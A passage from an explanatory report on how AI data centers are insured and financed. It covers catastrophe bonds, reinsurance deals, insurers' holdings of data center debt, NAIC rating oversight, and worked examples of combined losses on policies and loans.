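Data centers could suit these investors in some ways. Claims Journal points out that investors would take on the risk of a tornado without the risk that AI turns out to be unprofitable. Many catastrophe bonds already cover hurricanes and earthquakes, so the risk of a tornado in Ohio would diversify their buyers' holdings more than the risk of a hurricane hitting campuses in Texas.

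Price is the main obstacle. A catastrophe bond's investors put up the whole limit, so they can't use the same money to support ten policies, as an insurer can. The earlier $350 million example is close to how such a bond would work, although investors might accept less than 5% for a risk that remote. Artemis reports that Swiss Re, which has experience on both sides of this market, took the view in September that investors' capital has to make economic sense compared with ordinary reinsurance.

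Some bonds have a "parametric" trigger, meaning they pay when a measurement such as wind speed passes a set level. Gonzalez of Swiss Re mentions parametric products among the options for very large risks. They can pay quickly because nobody has to agree on the repair bill. But the owner could have severe damage and receive nothing if the recorded wind speed was slightly too low. A lender may dislike that risk even more than a modest coverage limit.

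There has been far more talk than completed business. In June, Kinzer expected securitization (turning insurance risk into investments) to become more necessary but said the market was "not there today". Artemis' *Securitization critical to meet data centre opportunity risk capital needs* reports that Dean Klisura, who runs Marsh's reinsurance broker, Guy Carpenter, has called securitization critical. Klisura also warned that the investors would need a lot of capital. Claims Journal reports that the investment firm Euler ILS Partners is working with insurers to underwrite specialist policies, and that other investors have asked Aon how they can take part.

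Zurich has completed a more traditional deal, a $1 billion quota share reinsurance for data centers that it announced in August (Evans, 2026, *Zurich secures $1bn data centre quota share*). In a quota share, reinsurers take a fixed percentage of an insurer's premiums and pay the same percentage of its claims. For instance, if Zurich insured $500 million of a campus and reinsurers took 40%, a total loss would cost Zurich $300 million instead of $500 million. The deal is good evidence that reinsurers will back grouped data center risks, but it doesn't show that bond investors will back a single campus. None of these reports describes a completed catastrophe bond for a single campus.

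By December, specialists in the field were more confident. Willard (2026) reports in *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures* that speakers at an AM Best webinar said insurance-linked securities can absorb data center exposures, but that pricing and the concentration of risk remain problems. Because these specialists earn their living from such investments, their doubts about the price are more informative than their optimism about the amount of money available.

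## Insurers as investors in data centers

Insurers can also lose money on a data center because they own part of its debt. They hold premiums for years before paying many of their claims, and they invest the money in the meantime. US insurers had $9.6 trillion in cash and investments at the end of 2025, according to *U.S. Insurance Industry's Cash and Invested Assets Grow to $9.6 Trillion* (Wong and Vento, 2026). Wong and Vento work for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate their rules. AM Best warned only briefly that some of this money may be in data centers, and its press release gave no figures.

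### How insurers finance data centers

The simplest way for an insurer to invest in data centers is to buy ordinary bonds from a technology company or from a data center owner such as Equinix. The whole company owes that debt, so a fire at one campus hardly matters to the bondholders.

Debt tied to a single project depends much more on what happens at that site. Manzi, Georges and colleagues, writing for S&P, explain that a developer usually takes out a project loan, often from banks, to pay for construction, and that once the site is open and the tenant is paying, the owner can sell bonds that the rent will repay. Owners sold about $50 billion of such securities between 2021 and September 2025. The biggest projects also use private credit, as in the $27.3 billion financing for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, through a company called Beignet Investor. According to S&P Global Ratings,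 private investors stepped in after traditional lenders reached their own limits for data centers.

Insurers can also invest in private equity funds that own data centers, where they get paid only after the lenders. They report such funds under "other long-term invested assets", which grew 10.3% to $637.9 billion in 2025, according to *Double-Digit Increase in U.S. Insurers’ Other Long-Term Invested Assets* (Vento and Wong, 2026). That category covers many other investments, so the growth may have little to do with AI.

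One insurer can easily make several of these investments at once. *Insurance Themes*, from the investment manager Voya, points out that an insurer could own Meta's shares and bonds, debt on one of its data centers and a loan for its chips. Four investment teams might hold these without knowing about each other.

Banks may also pass the default risk on existing loans to insurers. *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (Duarte and Shaw, 2026) reports that Barclays wants default protection on more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt. An insurer that sold this protection would lose money if the borrowers defaulted, even though the loans would not appear among its investments.

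### Why life insurers probably hold more of it

AM Best wrote its report for property/casualty insurers, but this debt suits life insurers better. A property insurer may need billions of dollars within months of a hurricane, so it keeps much of its money in assets it can sell quickly. A life insurer that sells annuities, which turn customers' savings into later income, can predict much better when it will have to pay. It can therefore hold a rarely traded 20-year bond and earn extra interest for doing so. *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators* (Rosanes, 2026) links insurers' growing holdings of private debt to strong annuity sales and the search for yield.

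Ownership is another reason. Privately owned insurers' share of US life industry assets rose from 2.5% to nearly 20% in 14 years (Recamara, 2026, *Privately-owned insurers now hold nearly 20% of US life industry assets*). Some of these insurers belong to investment firms that also arrange private loans. For example, Apollo owns Athene, and KKR owns Global Atlantic. Private credit exceeds 15% at some such insurers, including Athene and Global Atlantic, according to a Barclays finding cited in Insurance Business' *US life insurers' private credit push is creating liquidity and concentration risks*.

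The insurer that pays for a wrecked campus and the insurer that owns its bonds will therefore often be different companies. But groups such as Allianz and Zurich sell both property and life insurance, so one group could bear both losses.

### What the NAIC is asking

In June 2026, days before AM Best's report came out, the *Financial Times* reported that the NAIC was reviewing insurers' data center holdings. According to *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026), the review covers tenants' creditworthiness, the clauses that let them leave their leases, and whether the construction companies have a record of delays and cost overruns. These checks are sensible because projects have received investment-grade ratings (BBB− or better) before construction was finished.

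The details come from unnamed people. The NAIC said in a statement only that its Securities Valuation Office reviews many types of investment, including data centers, as part of its ongoing work. The NAIC has announced no findings, and neither Lucas nor PropertyCasualty360 (2026) gives a total for the holdings under review.

Most of these ratings are private, meaning the agency doesn't publish them, though insurers must file them with the NAIC. A rating determines how much capital an insurer has to hold against a bond. If the rules required $2 of capital for every $100 of a well-rated bond and $6 for a weaker one, a $200 million holding would need $4 million with the better rating and $12 million with the weaker one. The insurer therefore benefits from a generous rating, and outsiders can't easily check it. S&P Global (2026) notes that public filings don't even show how much an insurer relies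 on each rating agency.

Since January 2026 the NAIC has been able to override a rating that differs from its own analysis by more than three notches. If an agency rated a bond A− and the NAIC considered it three notches lower, at BBB−, the rating would stand. The NAIC could step in only if it considered the bond BB+ or worse, which is below investment grade. *Regulatory Update* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, mentions a report by the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office that the growing number of private ratings was straining the office's resources.

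Regulators are concerned about private credit well beyond data centers. In August an NAIC working group sought more detailed reporting on private credit, according to *NAIC Report* (Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues, 2026). By September the NAIC was planning tighter checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance for insurers' $1.2 trillion of private credit, according to *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026).

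### How much money is involved

No one has published a 2026 total for insurers' data center investments, and the closest figures are much broader. Reinsurance News reports that Moody's, a credit rating agency, found US life insurers held $807 billion of private credit and other hard-to-sell debt. This was 20% of their fixed-income investments, up from 18% a year earlier. *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that nearly half of life insurers' bonds are privately placed. However, any ordinary company can issue bonds this way.

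Manzi and colleagues put the debt behind data center deals over five years at more than $300 billion. If US insurers owned $300 billion of it, that would be about 3% of their $9.6 trillion. They must own much less, since banks and other investors hold a lot of this debt, so 3% is a rough ceiling for the industry as a whole. A few insurers could still have far more than 3%, and the ceiling is rising. In August, S&P forecast that AI infrastructure investment would exceed $1.3 trillion by 2027.

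### How the debt could lose value

Rent repays most project debt, so losing a tenant is the most direct threat. Rating agencies measure the safety margin with a debt service coverage ratio, which is a project's income divided by its debt payments. KBRA, another rating agency, expects an average ratio of 1.14 for a project with four long leases. At that ratio, income could fall by about 12% and still cover the payments. If the four leases paid equal rent and one ended, the ratio would drop to about 0.86. KBRA accepts the thin margin partly because the leases restrict the tenants' right to terminate.

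Some agreements let tenants leave early if the operator misses its availability targets, Sharon Haran of Parametrix told Insurance Times, calling this "a death penalty to the project". Parametrix sells insurance against this risk, but it still matters to lenders because a series of outages too short for a business interruption claim could lead a tenant to leave.

Even a tenant that stays to the end of its lease may not renew. Manzi and colleagues expect many leases to expire around the same time, in roughly ten years, and consider remote campuses hard to convert to other uses. KBRA (2026) is concerned about loans that the borrower repays only partly before they come due, because repaying the rest depends on finding a new lender.

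Chips lose value faster than buildings. Suppose a lender provides $800 million against $1 billion of chips, and the borrower repays $100 million a year for eight years. After four years, the borrower owes $400 million. If newer chips have reduced the old ones' resale value to $250 million and the borrower defaults, the lender loses $150 million. A four-year loan would have avoided this loss but doubled the annual payments. A loan on the building alone carries less of this risk because the tenant usually buys the chips, although new technology can make older buildings less attractive too.

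Power is a problem for projects that haven't opened. Marsh's Sedat Kunt told ENR that he expects developers to overbuild and added, "I don't think we have enough power". Local opposition can also stop a project, and Insurance Journal's *Data Centers Face Downgrade Risk Amid Local Pushback, S&P Says* (2026) reports that moratoriums and cancellations could lead to lower credit ratings. Delay in start-up insurance wouldn't compensate lenders in either case, because nothing would have been damaged.

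A fall in demand for AI computing would be worse because it could hurt many projects at once. After the dot-com boom, data center vacancy reached 50% to 70% in places such as Northern Virginia and Dallas, according to Manzi and colleagues. Developers now usually sign a tenant before they build, which protects lenders as long as the tenant can pay. But in a slump, some tenants might fail when replacements are hardest to find.

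### What uninsured damage does to the debt

S&P Global considers uninsured risk when assessing project debt. Its method for rating data center securitizations includes an assessment of insurance coverage, and in June it described the insurance gap as a possible "capital-structure constraint". Wells quotes S&P's reasoning that available cover supports the part of a site's value that lenders expect to recover after a disaster.

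In the earlier example of a $10 billion campus, a tornado that caused $6 billion of damage left an $8 billion loan backed by only $4 billion of surviving property and $2.5 billion of insurance. Lenders who wanted full repayment after such a storm would lend no more than $6.5 billion. To borrow more, the owner would have to buy more insurance, pay more interest or find a guarantor. The Hyperion financing includes guarantees that cover insurance shortfalls, according to Carrier Management.

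Uninsured risk should therefore lower a project's rating unless a financially strong party backs the debt. It is less clear how well investors understand this. Captive International reports S&P's view that the risk "may currently be underappreciated", partly because each project's insurance is arranged differently. S&P's public comments don't include an estimate of how many notches a given insurance shortfall would take off a rating.

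### An illustrative example: one site, two investments

Suppose an insurer covers 2% of every layer of the policy on that $10 billion campus, or $50 million of the $2.5 billion limit. It also owns $200 million, or 2.5%, of the campus's $8 billion debt. All lenders rank equally, and the table excludes reinsurance.

| Event | Loss on the policy | Loss on the debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion fire, fully insured | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
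| $6 billion tornado, sponsor repays the debt | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| $6 billion tornado, no guarantee | $50 million | $37.5 million | $87.5 million |
| Same tornado, surviving property sells for half its value | $50 million | $87.5 million | $137.5 million |
| Tenant leaves an undamaged campus, which sells for $5 billion | $0 | $75 million | $75 million |

The insurer loses money on both the policy and the loan only when insured damage exceeds the policy limit and nobody makes up the difference. In the fire, the insurer's $20 million payout helps repair the property that secures its loan. When the tenant leaves, the policy pays nothing because there is no damage.

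The fourth row combines a storm with a weak market. If demand for AI computing had already fallen, the owner would have less reason to rebuild and buyers would offer less for what was left. The insurer could also lose more than the table shows if it owned riskier debt. Suppose its $200 million were part of a $1 billion junior portion that absorbs losses first. The $1.5 billion shortfall in the third row would wipe out that portion, and the insurer would lose the full $250 million.

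An insurer that had reinsured 80% of its share of the policy would lose only $10 million on it, while its loss on the debt would stay the same. It could then easily lose more on the bonds than on the policy. Urosevic (2026) reports in *Insurers warned over ‘invisible’ accumulation risk in hyperscale data centers* that S&P's analysts have warned that one site can reappear unnoticed across an insurer's policies and reinsurance treaties. To find the double exposure in this example, the insurer would also have to compare those policies with its investments.

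### Reasons to think the risk is contained

The best argument for these investments is that the tenants are financially strong. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm, says a bond's rating follows the tenant's when a highly rated hyperscaler leases a whole campus until the bond matures and guarantees the rent. It cites Hyperion and an Oracle-backed campus in Michigan, and it advised on both. An insurer that owns such bonds relies mostly on Meta or Oracle to pay. The investment firms Ares, Blue Owl and Blackstone also emphasize their long leases, according to EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026). These firms have an interest in reassuring investors, but Manzi and colleagues expect little harm to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon or Meta even if AI adoption is slow.

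The tenants are spending heavily, though. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free operating cash flow for all six hyperscalers in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. They could still pay rent, since they could build less. But Moody's has pointed to data center loans due between 2027 and 2029, so some projects may need new loans while their tenants are also borrowing heavily.

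There is some evidence of diversification across insurers. The Chicago Fed's *Assessing Life Insurers' Interconnectedness Through Corporate Credit Investments* (2026) compared 41 life insurers' holdings in 2016 and 2024, scoring each pair from 0 (no bonds in common) to 1 (identical portfolios). For private placements, the average score fell from 0.062 to 0.056, so a single bad bond should do less damage across the industry. But the share of pairs with more overlap than chance would explain rose slightly, from 19.1% to 21.2%, with the highest overlap mainly among smaller insurers. The study doesn't separate data centers from other investments, and its data end before many of the largest AI deals. It also compares bonds rather than tenants, so two insurers holding different Meta-backed bonds would score as having no overlap on those investments.

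Limits on holdings have a similar weakness. State laws commonly restrict how much an insurer can invest in one issuer, but each project usually borrows through its own company. If the cap were 3% per issuer, an insurer with a $50 billion portfolio could put $1 billion into each of ten projects with the same tenant, leaving 20% of its portfolio dependent on that tenant. Officials at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, say such off-balance-sheet deals are increasing insurers' exposure to hyperscalers, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). A cap on total exposure to each tenant would work better if it covered the tenant's shares and corporate bonds as well as project debt and chip loans.
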